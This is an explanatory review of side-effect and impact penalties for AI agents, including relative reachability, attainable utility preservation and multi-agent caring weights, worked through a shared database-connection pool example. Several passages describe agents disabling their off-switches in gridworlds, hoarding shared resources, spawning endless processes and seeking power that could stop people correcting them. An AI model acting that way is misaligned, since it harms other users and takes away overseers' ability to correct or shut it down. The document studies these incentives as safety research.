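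Krakovna later changed her mind about this baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. After that, the broken vase is part of the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* that started endless monitoring processes were in a similar position. A stepwise penalty might have penalized them for starting a process but would have given them no reason to stop one.

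For each agent, the authors tried eight penalty weights and chose the one that did best on a measure of true performance that the agent could not see. The definitions behaved as the theory predicts in cases designed to distinguish them. However, these experiments come from an earlier period of AI research and provide little evidence about how a language model with database access would respond to such a penalty.

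### Keeping later tasks possible

Relative reachability began as a plausible formula, whereas the 2020 paper tried to derive one from a reason for caring about side effects. The reason is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, breaking a vase matters because somebody may want to put flowers in it.

The method gives the agent an extra reward for being able to do later tasks. When the agent finishes its work, and occasionally before then, it is given a hypothetical new task that starts from the current state. The task is to reach a goal state drawn at random from all possible states. If the goal is N steps away, the task is worth γ^N, so the agent does best by leaving as many goals as possible within easy reach.

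By itself this brings back the sushi problem, since an eaten dish rules out every later task that involves it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give a precise test for interference: take away the reward for the current task, and see whether the agent could still gain by departing from the default. If it could, the extra reward gives it a reason to meddle. Their solution is an imaginary reference agent that starts from the state the default would have led to. The real agent gets credit for a later task only when both have reached the goal, and whichever arrives first has to wait. A task then has the value

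γ^max(N, N′)

where N′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can never complete a sushi task, and the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish.

The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere when events are predictable. It also shows that, under the same condition, the incentives match those of relative reachability with an inaction baseline. The earlier arithmetic for the pool therefore still applies, with almost no penalty for a seizure and a large one for a leak.

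In the experiments, the agent took the sushi every time without the reference agent and never with it. A neural-network approximation of the exact method interfered in about 5% of attempts. In the hardest grid, it caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without any extra reward. The exact method ran out of memory on that grid, even though it held only three boxes and three coins.

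The proof doesn't extend to environments with random events. The paper's example is a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere when the person is going to knock over the vase, and it shouldn't disturb the vase the rest of the time. This requires comparing its behaviour with what would have happened on that occasion without it. A simulation can replay the occasion without the agent, but a shop can't replay its lunchtime and would have to estimate how many customers would have come.

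### When the later task is somebody else's

In the shop example, the agent shouldn't make it impossible for the website to serve the customers who arrive at noon. A future-task penalty may not prevent this, because it values a later task by how soon the agent itself could complete it. An agent holding all 100 connections could close 60 of them and start serving customers a step later, so the task would lose little value. But the website has to serve those customers, and it can't close the agent's connections.

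The same gap came up in the comments on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), a LessWrong post explaining these proposals. Alexander Turner, who developed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation, remarked that a thief could easily give back your television, but that doesn't mean you can get the thief to do it. Naiff and Goel's review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), calls such measures "indexical" because they compare worlds by what the agent itself can attain in them. *Be Considerate* (2021) criticises earlier work on side effects for the same reason and adds other people's welfare and abilities to the agent's reward.

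Changing whose abilities count would not be enough. Suppose the measure were how soon the website could have 60 connections. If the agent finishes in a minute and a step lasts a minute, the website could have them one step later than otherwise, and the task loses only 0.01 of its value. The loss is small because these later tasks have no deadline, but a customer who gets an error at noon may not be there a minute later. If the task were to serve the noon customers at noon, a seizure would reduce its value from 1 to 0, while an agent that took 40 connections would not affect it.

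With both changes, the measure would distinguish a harmless share from a harmful one. It would also require information about when the website is busy and how many connections the website uses, which the original proposals were meant to do without. Neither change is needed for the leak, because a connection that nobody can recover is lost to both the agent and the website, so the agent's own abilities are a good proxy for everybody's.

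Some later work would help the shop even less. *All's Well That Ends Well* proposes penalties based on the distance between states, and proves that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. This makes the penalty simpler to use, and the paper reports that it prevented side effects in several gridworlds. But an agent that starves the website for a minute and then releases everything has no final impact on the pool.

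### Unsafe defaults and useful changes

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that all of these baselines have serious problems. Doing nothing, for example, is often unsafe. If an agent driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car crashes, and a penalty measured against a crash won't discourage much. The same problem arises with an agent whose job is to clear abandoned database connections. If it does nothing, the connection pool fills up, so a full pool counts as the default and the penalty gives the agent no reason to prevent one.

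The 2020 paper gives a partial answer. The baseline represents only what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it didn't cause. The reward for the task should give the agent its reason to prevent those events. That works for the agent that clears connections, because its task is to keep the pool open. It works less well for harm that lies outside the task. Krakovna and colleagues concede that if the default on a winding road is always a crash, the driving agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

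The predictions are also flawed because stepwise penalties usually assume that the agent takes one action and then stops. An agent deciding whether to jump therefore can't take its landing into account. An agent that opened 40 connections and planned to close them two and a half minutes later would have to assume it would never close them. Lindner and colleagues suggest basing the predictions on the agent's actual plan.

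Offsetting is harder to deal with because some of it is useful. People want the agent to close the door behind it but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline discourages both, while the inaction baseline allows both. Krakovna proposes using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to protect the result, by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays whole instead of once for the rescue.

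Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it accept other damage. Second, many tasks have no clear moment of completion. This matters least for the sales report, which is either finished or not, but it applies to an agent that monitors a database all day. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They would rather the designer draw a diagram of causes and effects, forbid the agent from undoing effects that follow from its goal, and let it undo all others. They admit that they can do this only for tasks with a definite goal. On AXRP, Krakovna agreed that it is difficult to list all the good effects that should follow from a task, and considered the choice of baseline an open question.

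The most relevant objection for shared resources is that the size of an effect doesn't show whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant run by an agent that is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The agent may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Raising λ enough to prevent the poison release would shut the plant down, and lowering it would let the poison out. A penalty on the number of connections an agent holds has the same defect, because it would penalize 100 connections at four in the morning more than 50 at noon, although only the 50 would hurt anybody.

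Penalties can also discourage unexpected benefits. Relative reachability mostly avoids this because it ignores gains. An agent that happened to free 20 leaked connections while preparing its report would have an impact of 0.0001. Versions that penalise changes in either direction would give it a penalty of 0.196, the same as for causing the leak.

One response is to give some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest. This would improve the treatment of leaks. The first leak of 20 connections uses up only spare capacity, while the third leaves the website short, and heavier weights on the states the website depends on would reflect the difference. Weights would not help with a seizure, because the only state that becomes harder to reach is the baseline. Even if that state had all the weight, the impact would be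 0.01 whether the seizure took one connection or a hundred.

Choosing weights also requires work that a general penalty was meant to save, and the designer can get the weights wrong as easily as the original reward. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that a useful measure of impact probably can't be neutral about what people value. She thought keeping the penalty separate from the task reward might still help, because people could more easily see what the agent has learned to avoid.

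## Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures how well an agent could still pursue a set of other goals. Relative reachability instead counts the states the agent can still reach, most of which don't matter to anyone at the shop. Turner and colleagues proposed AUP for designers who expect to get a reward wrong the first time. They treat reward design as a game with several rounds, in which the designer writes a reward, sees what goes wrong when the agent acts on it, and writes a better one. An agent that has kept its ability to pursue many goals can probably pursue the corrected goal too, even though nobody knew at the start what it would be.

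### The formula

The designer first supplies some auxiliary rewards, which are goals that nobody asks the agent to pursue. Each auxiliary reward Rᵢ has its own Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a), which assumes that the agent devotes itself entirely to Rᵢ after taking action a. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

penalty(s, a) = sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The units are arbitrary. Multiplying an auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change the best way to pursue it, but it makes that reward's share of the penalty ten times as large. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a scaling term. If all the auxiliary rewards are positive, this can be the total the agent could attain after doing nothing:

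scale(s) = sum over all i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for its task. Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks R might be.

The vertical bars mean that AUP penalizes a gain in ability as much as an equal loss. It penalizes gains, even though a more able agent could serve the corrected goal better, because the designer has to be able to make the correction. Suppose someone is about to switch off a factory robot. If the robot does nothing, it will be switched off and unable to pursue any goal, so its Q-values are low. If it hides, they are much higher. AUP penalizes this difference, whereas a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding. AUP would also penalize a robot for switching itself off unprompted, because that is a loss of ability.

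The wider aim, according to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is to build capable agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own, even if nobody has fully solved alignment. This makes AUP look promising for shared resources, since an agent that hoards connections or money becomes better able to do almost anything that needs them.

### Two auxiliary rewards for the pool

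Suppose the shop's designer picks two auxiliary rewards and a discount factor of 0.9. Reward A gives 1 for each minute in which the agent holds at least 80 connections. Reward B gives 1 for each minute in which at least 60 connections are free, meaning that they work and the agent doesn't hold them. A reward of 1 every minute forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, or 9 if it starts a minute late.

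If the agent does nothing, it could start collecting A in a minute and is already collecting B. The values are 9 for A and 10 for B, and the scale is 19. If it takes all 100 connections, it collects A at once but can't collect B until it releases them, so the values become 10 for A and 9 for B. Each value has changed by 1, so the scaled penalty is 2/19.

| What the agent does | Value of A | Value of B | Scaled penalty |
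|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Takes 40 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Takes 70 | 9 | 9 | 1/19, about 0.053 |
| Takes all 100 | 10 | 9 | 2/19, about 0.105 |
| Leaks 20 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Leaks 21 | 0 | 10 | 9/19, about 0.474 |

Suppose the penalty applies once, when the agent opens the connections, and the task reward still shrinks by 1% a minute. With λ below 0.05, the agent takes all 100. Between 0.05 and about 0.23, it takes 79, just short of the number that counts for A, and leaves the website 39 connections short. Above 0.23, it takes 40, which is the right number for the shop at noon. It also takes 40 at four in the morning, when taking 100 would hurt nobody, because neither auxiliary reward depends on the time of day.

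Only reward B protects the website. With A alone, the agent could take 79 connections without penalty, and no λ would make it leave more than 21. With B alone, a large enough λ would still limit the agent to 40. So AUP counts hoarding as a gain in the agent's power, but it counts harm to the website only if an auxiliary reward happens to encode what the website needs.

Balogh (2026) proves a similar result for learning agents in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. If neither an agent's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, changing which outcomes harm that person does not change what the agent learns. With only reward A, the shop's agent would behave the same way whether the website needed 60 connections or five.

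Even B must be worded carefully. If it counted only idle connections, it would give no reward at busy hours, because the website itself uses 60 connections then. B would therefore fail to detect a seizure at the only time when one does harm.

The leak's penalty is 0 because the 80 connections that still work are enough for both A and B. Relative reachability ranked the leak far above the seizure. Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of AUP in which the auxiliary rewards are given for being in particular states, so the reversal comes from the choice of rewards. One more leaked connection would put A permanently out of reach and raise the penalty to 0.474. The threshold is 21 leaked connections only because the designer set A to require 80 working ones.

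Penalizing gains causes another problem, because an agent can be penalized more for repairing damage than for causing it. Suppose two leaks have left only 60 working connections, so that A is unattainable. An agent that repairs 20 broken connections makes A attainable again and receives a penalty of 9/10, nearly twice what it would have received for causing the second leak.

AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so it can also penalize the agent for returning connections. If doing nothing leaves them open, an agent holding all 100 gets another penalty of 2/19 for closing them. Once it has its reward for the sales report, it does best to keep the whole pool idle.

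Money works differently because spending it closes off options permanently. Suppose the accounting agent from the earlier case had a budget of $50,000, and an auxiliary reward gave 1 a minute for as long as at least $45,000 remained. At about $3.30 a call, the first 1,500 or so calls would incur no penalty under AUP. The next call would incur a scaled penalty of 1, the whole value of that auxiliary reward, and the remaining 13,500 would again incur none. A designer could smooth this out with many rewards at different thresholds, but that would more or less amount to specifying the penalty for each level of spending directly.

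### Five gridworlds

In the original experiments, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, giving every state a value between 0 and 1. They expected this to work because the abilities needed for different goals overlap. An agent that has wrecked its surroundings is usually worse at pursuing most goals, including randomly chosen ones.

The researchers tested the idea in five small grids, each built around one side effect. In Options, the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path. In Correction, an off-switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. Offset reuses the vase on a conveyor belt, and in Interference the agent can block a pallet moving toward a person. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers deducted 2 for the side effect, but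 the agent never saw this deduction.

By default, the agents had 30 random auxiliary rewards, a discount factor of 0.996 and a λ of 0.67. They trained for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
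| AUP, counting only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, learned by trial and error | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, with planning | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The version that counted only losses disabled its off-switch, as expected from the argument for penalising gains. The trial-and-error version failed Correction for a different reason. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so waiting barely lowers its Q-values. In the paper's simplified example, with one auxiliary reward that gives 1 per step for staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1. It would have been 250 if the comparison had been with actually being off.

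The planning version fixed this by simulating further ahead. It compared the result of taking the action and then doing nothing up to the ninth step with the result of doing nothing throughout. This required a perfect model of the grid. At the shop, the comparison could also fail to detect the harm. If unused connections close by themselves, the pool is the same nine minutes after a seizure as it would have been without one, so the penalty is zero.

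Turner and colleagues thought relative reachability would probably pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and also counted gains. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for auxiliary rewards. The random rewards still did surprisingly well, and five of them were enough in Options. But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task in any of the grids where reaching the goal ends the episode. Ending the episode made every auxiliary reward unattainable, which set the scaled penalty to exactly 1, equal to the reward for the task.

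Random auxiliary rewards would work badly for the pool because the penalty would barely depend on how many connections the agent takes. Opening connections changes what the agent collects this minute under each auxiliary reward, and afterwards it can move to whichever state has the highest reward. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, regardless of the states they are assigned to. The penalty for taking one connection is therefore about the same as for taking a hundred, roughly 0.035 after scaling with a discount factor of 0.9. The penalty for leaking 20 is only slightly higher. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for the leak would be two to three times that for a seizure, but the penalty for taking 40 connections would still be lower than for taking 100 only by chance.

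### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to a much harder setting, SafeLife, which has billions of states where the earlier grids had dozens. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent is rewarded for building or removing certain patterns, but gets no reward for leaving intact the fragile green patterns nearby, which a careless agent destroys.

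An agent could not have learned Q-values for random rewards over so many states, so the researchers let it explore for 100,000 steps and trained a small neural network to compress its observations into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent about another million steps learning Q-values for it and 3.9 million learning the task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version also dropped the scaling term and used a plain average over the auxiliary rewards.

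The researchers compared the green cells at the end of each episode with how they would have evolved without the agent. In the simplest building task, the AUP agent caused 28% of the side effects of an ordinary agent. In a version where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% and earned 11% more reward. In a more crowded version, it caused 63% and earned less reward. In the removal task, AUP prevented only about a quarter of the damage.

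A cruder penalty, which penalized every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more damage than AUP in the three tasks without random changes, but the agent earned less reward. In the fourth task, which had random changes, the agent usually wandered and earned nothing. This is some evidence that AUP distinguishes lasting damage from harmless change. Under AUP, the agent received little penalty for pushing crates because it could always push them back.

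The method was sensitive to its settings. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 roughly halved the side effects but cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at λ = 5 the agent stopped moving. Adding auxiliary rewards, which had helped in the small grids, also worsened the results. With eight of them, the agent earned almost nothing, which Turner and colleagues said surprised them.

These experiments are several years old, and neither set included a second user who needed something the agent was holding. SafeLife scores side effects only at the end of the episode, so it would not count a shortage that had already passed. The results are more relevant to the leak than to the seizure. They suggest that an agent can learn to avoid lasting damage without a list of things to leave alone, at least when the damage affects what the agent could do later.

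The same technique might work on the pool, but only by accident, because the network learns to summarise what the agent has seen and its summary might leave out what the website needs. Suppose the network compressed the shop's database into one number, the share of connections the agent holds. With the 2019 scaling and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty would be 0.11 for taking all 100 connections and 0.04 for taking 40, so it would rise in proportion to the number taken. If the number instead tracked the time of day, the agent couldn't change it and the penalty would always be zero.

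### A goal revealed later

AUP started from the intuition that keeping options open prepares an agent for a correction. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, made this precise as the delayed specification game. The agent starts out knowing only which rewards are possible and how likely each one is. Later, a human who knows the true reward reveals it, and the agent pursues it from then on. One example is an Uber driver without a passenger, who does well to wait near many likely customers.

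They prove that the best behaviour before the reveal maximises the reward the agent expects to collect in the meantime, averaged over the possible goals, plus its power when the reveal comes. Power here means how well the agent could then do on average across those goals. If the chance of a reveal is the same at every step, p, this is equivalent to penalising the loss of power compared with doing nothing, with weight p/(1 − p). The weight is 1 if the agent expects the reveal after two steps and 1/9 if it expects it after ten. The penalty weight therefore has a clearer meaning than it had in 2019, since it reflects how soon the agent expects to be corrected. An agent that expects an early correction should give up more reward to stay ready for it.

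They let agents act for ten steps in two of the old grids and then gave them a new goal. Across 1,000 random goals, the AUP agent did better than an ordinary one 78% of the time in Options but only 49% of the time in Damage, and the researchers did not know why. When the new goal was to avoid the side effect, the AUP agent did far better. It did only slightly worse when the goal was the exact opposite, so it had kept both possibilities open.

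The game handles the website's need for connections at noon badly, even though that need resembles a goal revealed later. Suppose the true goal will turn out to be A or B, with equal odds. Doing nothing and seizing the whole pool both leave the agent with an average value of 9.5. If A is three times as likely as B, seizing the pool is better, at 9.75 against 9.25. The game rewards gains in power that AUP would penalise, so an agent preparing for an unknown task has a reason to stockpile connections. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent maximising its own power in a world it shares with people may prevent them from correcting it.

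Another mismatch is that the website's need never becomes the agent's goal. The human in the game is the agent's designer, and only the designer can reveal a goal. The closest parallel in the recorded cases is Read the Docs' complaint about the faulty crawler, which came after the money for the bandwidth was spent. If the resource were renewable, revealing the goal late would at least protect the next hour's customers.

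A designer could account for the website in the game by including "prepare the report and leave 60 connections free" among the possible true goals. The agent would then expect to lose reward for every minute the website is starved of connections, even before the reveal. But the designer would need to know what the website needs to write that goal, and with that knowledge could have written reward B instead.

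### The dispute over impact measures

In April 2019 Turner asked on LessWrong for the *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Several answers concerned what an impact measure should measure. Krakovna pointed out that random goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Daniel Filan argued that any computer doing important work slightly changes the weather, which changes whom people meet and which children they have. A useful measure would need a description of the world close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Building that description might take as much human input as teaching the agent what people value, which would make the impact measure redundant.

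Krakovna replied that designing an impact measure only has to be easier than teaching an agent all of human values. A set of auxiliary rewards covering a broad sample of what people care about might be enough, with the agent generalising to the rest. In 2019, Turner and colleagues had similarly suggested training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and reusing the Q-values from those tasks as the penalty when it got a more ambitious job. For the shop, this would mean training the agent to run the website before letting it prepare reports. The idea is reasonable and would probably produce something like reward B, but it gives up much of the method's original appeal, that the designer wouldn't have to know what the agent might disturb.

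The commenter Vaniver objected that impact measures conflate costs, which people want to keep low, with side effects, some of which are good. Telling an agent to score high on a goal and low on a cost works only if the designer has specified both correctly. In the shop example, suppose the penalty is correct and λ is 1, which is ample, but the operator overvalues the report a hundredfold. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing λ by it, so the effective λ is 0.01 and the agent takes all 100 connections.

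Rohin Shah, quoted in the same thread, doubted that a measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. The pool shows a mild form of this conflict. Random rewards don't depend on anyone's values, but they can't be used to tell a harmless share from a harmful one. Reward B can be used for this because somebody wrote the website's need into it.

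Wei Dai noted that AUP seems to aim at avoiding catastrophic side effects, a lower bar than avoiding all bad ones. An AI that was safe only because of AUP would therefore be unsuitable for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget. Preparing a sales report is an ordinary job, and a minute without customers is not a catastrophe. *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* replies to critics who expect too much that nobody meant impact penalties to be a complete solution to alignment. That is fair, but the shop needs much less than a complete solution, and AUP meets that need only with the help of reward B.

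Choosing λ is also difficult. A common procedure is to start high and lower λ until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer doing this can jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. This would happen on the pool with random rewards. Above a λ of about 28, the agent never opens a connection, and just below it, the agent would, on average, do best to take all 100. With A and B, the useful range is wide because 40 connections incur no penalty at any λ. Lindner and colleagues also note that a penalty weight can correspond to a constraint on the agent's behaviour, which may be easier for a designer to state. At the shop, the constraint would be to leave 60 connections free.

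The need for Q-values may be the biggest practical obstacle. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list it among the main limitations of AUP, along with having no principled way to set λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their own method accepts scores from any source in place of Q-values and adjusts λ during use. The Q-values for the pool took a few lines of arithmetic because the example specifies exactly how connections open and close. For the accounting agent, somebody would have had to estimate what the company could still do with its money and ledger after each of 15,000 calls, at more than four a second.

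## Penalties for harm to other users, with one agent and with many

In the shop example, attainable utility preservation protected the website only because somebody had written reward B with the website in mind. A more direct fix is to make the agent's reward depend on how well the other users do. *Be Considerate* does this by adding other users' rewards to the agent's, and it criticised earlier penalties for being based only on the agent's own abilities.

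### A share in other users' rewards

The simplest version assumes that the agent works alone and that others arrive after it has finished. The agent earns its ordinary reward multiplied by a weight, α₁. On its last step it also receives

γ × α₂ × sum over all V of P(V) × V(s′)

where s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a guess at some other user's value function, meaning the total future reward that user can expect from a given state, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The paper calls α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". With α₂ at zero, the agent is indifferent to everyone else.

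The researchers tested this in a grid modelled on Minecraft. Two agents, one after the other, must each build a box in a factory that has only one key. With α₂ at zero, the first agent keeps the key when it leaves. With a small positive α₂, it puts the key back on its way out. With a larger α₂, it also brings wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent, even though the second agent could have fetched them with the same effort or less.

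Another version covers users who are active at the same time, as they are in the shop. On every step the agent receives

α₁ × its own reward + sum over other users i of αᵢ × (expected reward of user i on that step)

In the grid, both agents now start together, and each loses one point per step and 100 points if it can't finish its box. The outcome depends on how much weight the caring agent gives the other agent.

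| Weight on the other agent | Caring agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The caring agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so a weight just above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. If the weight is above 1, the caring agent also lets the other agent use the key first. It then loses eight points and the other agent gains eight, so the total stays the same.

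The end-of-task version would do little to protect the shop. If an agent takes all 100 connections for a minute and then releases them, the pool is back to normal when the task ends, but the customers who got errors have already left. This version would also not penalize the first leak of 20 connections if the website were the only other user, because the website can manage with the remaining 80.

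The step-by-step version works much better. Suppose the website earns 1 for every busy minute in which it has its 60 connections, and proportionally less when it has fewer. An agent that takes all 100 connections instead of 40 gains 0.015 for itself and reduces the website's earnings by 1. Any weight on the website's earnings above about 0.015 therefore makes the agent take 40 at noon. At four in the morning the website has no customers to lose, so the same agent takes 100. The shop wants both results, whereas attainable utility preservation with rewards A and B made the agent take 40 at both times.

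To get this result, the designer has to list the other users, work out what each of them values, and predict how much of it they lose when connections run short. *Be Considerate* suggests watching the environment, running simulations or asking many people, but doesn't try to solve the problem of getting realistic estimates. To handle uncertainty, it offers a worst-case version of the reward, which uses whichever estimate leaves the other users worst off. If the website probably needs 60 connections but might need 80, an agent with this reward and a large enough weight would take only 20.

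Rewards also need a common scale. If the website's reward counts orders and another program's reward counts rows processed, equal weights could make a single report that processes many rows outweigh all of the day's orders. The paper calls this a classic philosophical problem and says that choosing weights to correct for it may be difficult.

Caring about one user can also lead an agent to harm another. In one of the paper's examples, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that one of them owns. An agent that gives the owner a weight of 1 walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too. The same problem would arise in a shop where several teams share one database, because an agent that gives the website a heavy weight could delay the accounts department.

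### Twenty agents and forty spare connections

*Be Considerate* assumes that only one agent is learning and that everyone else behaves in a fixed way. This assumption fails when many agents are all deciding at once.

Suppose 20 agents look at the pool at noon. The website is using 60 connections, so each agent sees 40 to spare and takes five, well within the limit. Any one agent's choice would harm nobody if the other 19 took none. Together, though, the agents need 100 connections and the website needs 60, but the pool has only 100. If the agents get theirs first, as in the earlier examples, the website gets none.

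When several agents exhaust a shared resource, a penalty that compares the world with and without one agent gives the wrong total, and the size of the error depends on when the comparison is made.

| Situation | Connections the website would regain without one agent | Sum over the 20 agents | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent looks before any has acted | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Each agent holds 5 | 5 | 100 | 60 |
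| Each agent requests 10, and the pool is full | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Agents arrive one at a time and take 5 each | 0 for each of the first eight, 5 for each of the other twelve | 60 | 60 |

The sum is correct only when the agents arrive one at a time. Then the penalty also deters the ninth agent, because it can see that its five connections would be taken from the website's share. When the agents act at the same time, each would have to predict what the others are about to do.

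Better predictions don't fully solve the problem. If every agent expects the other 19 to take five connections each, every considerate agent holds back and 40 connections go unused. If they all then notice the unused connections, they may all try to take them a minute later. The agents could care appropriately about the website and still have no way to decide which eight of them should go first.

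### How much weight the group needs

Even with perfect predictions, the agents have to care enough about the group. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, calculate how much is enough in a simple congestion game. Each of n agents takes an amount xᵢ of a resource with capacity C. If X is the total they take, agent i's reward is

Rᵢ = xᵢ − (β/n) × max(0, X − C)

The number β, which is greater than 1, measures how much damage each unit of overload does. All n agents share the damage equally.

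Once the resource is overloaded, an agent that takes one more unit gains 1 and loses β/n. With five agents and a β of 1.6, its net gain is 0.68, so it keeps taking more. The group gains 1 and loses 1.6, which leaves it 0.6 worse off.

Mumcu and Yilmaz have each agent maximise a mixture instead:

(1 − λ) × its own reward + λ × the group's average reward

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, unlike the penalty weights in the earlier sections, which had no upper limit. The value to the agent of one more unit during an overload is now

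(1 − λ) × (1 − β/n) + λ × (1 − β)/n

Multiplying by n and collecting terms gives (n − β) − λ(n − 1). The agent stops wanting more when this is zero or less, so the weight has to satisfy

λ ≥ (n − β)/(n − 1)

With a β of 1.6, the threshold is 0.85 for five agents, and it would be 0.968 for the 20 agents in the crowd and 0.994 for 100 agents. In a large crowd, an agent therefore has to give almost all its weight to the group's average. A weight of 0.9 is enough for seven agents but not for eight, so if an operator tunes λ on a small team, the same agents could overload the resource when the team grows.

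An agent can meet this requirement without being selfless, because averaging dilutes everyone's reward. At the threshold, an agent in a group of five counts each other agent's reward at 53% of its own. The figure rises to 62% in a group of 100 and never exceeds 62.5%, which is 1/β. An agent in a large group must still give substantial weight to every other user, including those it has never dealt with.

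The threshold has a precedent in economics. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) ask what fraction of the group's total welfare must be added to each player's payoff before no player gains by departing alone from the group's best outcome. In one of their examples, players contribute to a common fund, which is multiplied by a factor c and divided equally among everyone. Converted to a weight on average welfare, their result for this game is (n − c)/(n − 1), the same formula as the threshold with c in place of β.

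Apt and Schäfer also analyse a standard version of the tragedy of the commons, in which no finite fraction is enough. The difference comes from how the harm begins. In the congestion game, use does no harm until the total reaches capacity, and then every unit does the same damage. If a resource gets gradually worse as people use more of it, a little extra use near the total that is best for the group gives the user a definite gain and barely reduces the group's welfare. Any remaining self-interest then pushes the total too high, though perhaps only slightly. The pool has a sharp limit at 40 spare connections, but a database that slows down a little with every query would be closer to the commons case.

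To test the threshold, Mumcu and Yilmaz simulated five agents sharing a capacity of 20 over 20 steps, and varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They repeated this with five small language models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. With β at 1.6, overload was common at low values of λ and fell sharply as λ approached 0.85, though some models improved gradually and others abruptly. With β at 3, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5. The one model they tried at that setting persistently overloaded the resource when λ was below 0.5 and stayed within capacity when λ was 0.5 or higher.

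The experiment provides better evidence about the scoring rule than about language models. A model proposed possible amounts, but a formula scored them using the known capacity, the known β and a running average of what agents had taken before, so no model had to work out how its request would affect others. Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest that a language model could judge the effect on the group where no such formula exists, and warn that noisy or late estimates may weaken the method.

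The scores also differ from the rewards in the proof. An agent's private score was its request divided by the largest allowed request, without subtracting its share of the damage. The group score was predicted welfare divided by a fixed reference value. The weight at which an overloaded agent stops asking for more therefore depends on β, the largest allowed request and the reference value, but not on n. If the largest request were 10 and the reference value 20, the agent would stop at a weight of about 0.77 when β is 1.6 and 0.5 when β is 3. The simulations support the prediction about β, but they do not test the claim that larger groups need a larger weight.

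For the shop, this framework has a further problem. It defines the group's welfare as the sum of the agents' own rewards, which leaves out the website, and in the crowd example the website bears the whole shortfall. If 20 agents maximise their own average reward with a λ of 1, they can share the entire pool and leave the website with nothing. To prevent this, the designer has to count the website as a member of the group, which requires the same knowledge of its needs as *Be Considerate* does.

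### Dividing the blame

A central program could measure the joint harm and penalize each agent for part of it, instead of asking every agent to consider the whole group. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) develops such a method for teams of robots. In one of its examples, a single robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow warehouse corridor bothers nobody, but several at once block the way for human workers.

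The robots first plan their own tasks without considering side effects. A monitor predicts the harm that the plans would cause together. For each robot, the method then asks how much lower the harm could have been if only the things under that robot's control had been different, such as the size of the shelf it was carrying. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot i's raw score is

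bᵢ = ½ × (worst possible harm + present harm − least harm robot i could have brought about alone)

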